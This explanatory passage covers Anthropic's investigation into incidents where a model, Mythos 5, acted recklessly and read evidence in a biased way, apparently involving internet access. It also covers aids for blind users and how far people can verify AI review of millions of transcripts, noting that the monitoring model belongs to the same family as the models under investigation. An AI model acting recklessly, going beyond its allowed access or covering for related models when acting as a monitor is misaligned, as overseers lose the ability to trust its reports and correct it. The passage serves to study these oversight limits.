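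Anthropic's investigators also gave too much weight to the models' written reasoning at first. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well the models act as their developers intend). In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts and examining the models' internal activity, it concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in a biased way. It also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

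### Help for blind people

Software that reads well is often the only way for blind people to read a sign, a letter or a picture. Inputs designed to defeat machines can therefore exclude blind people too, as Doty pointed out about an earlier font. Better machine perception removes part of that problem, and a blind person who can ask software what a photograph shows no longer has to wait for someone to describe it.

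But a blind user usually can't check the answer by looking. If a model misreads 1% of pictures and someone asks it about 50 a day, they will get a wrong description about every other day and may not know which one it was. Asking another model helps somewhat, but less than it would if different models made unrelated mistakes. Reliable confidence estimates would help here too, because the user would know when to ask another person. This is an inference from the research on advice described above, none of which tested blind users.

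### More material than people can check

AI will still read things that people miss, and better vision may widen this gap. Models can read text that is invisible to people, and they can read more visible text than any team of people could check.

For example, Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for similar incidents, but missed some that also involved internet access, including one from a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

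Without machine reading, most of the 9.2 million transcripts in this search would have gone unchecked. At one minute per transcript, one person would need about 77 years of full-time work to read them all, and some are hundreds of pages long. But the people responsible for the search had to trust most of Claude's decisions, and Claude is from the same family as the models under investigation.

Checking a random sample often misses rare errors. Suppose Claude cleared nearly all of the 9.2 million transcripts, and people read 1,000 of those and found no missed incidents. They could then be 95% confident that Claude had missed incidents in no more than about 0.3% of the transcripts it cleared, or about 27,600. To be equally confident that it had missed fewer than ten, they would have to read about 2.4 million, again finding no missed incidents.
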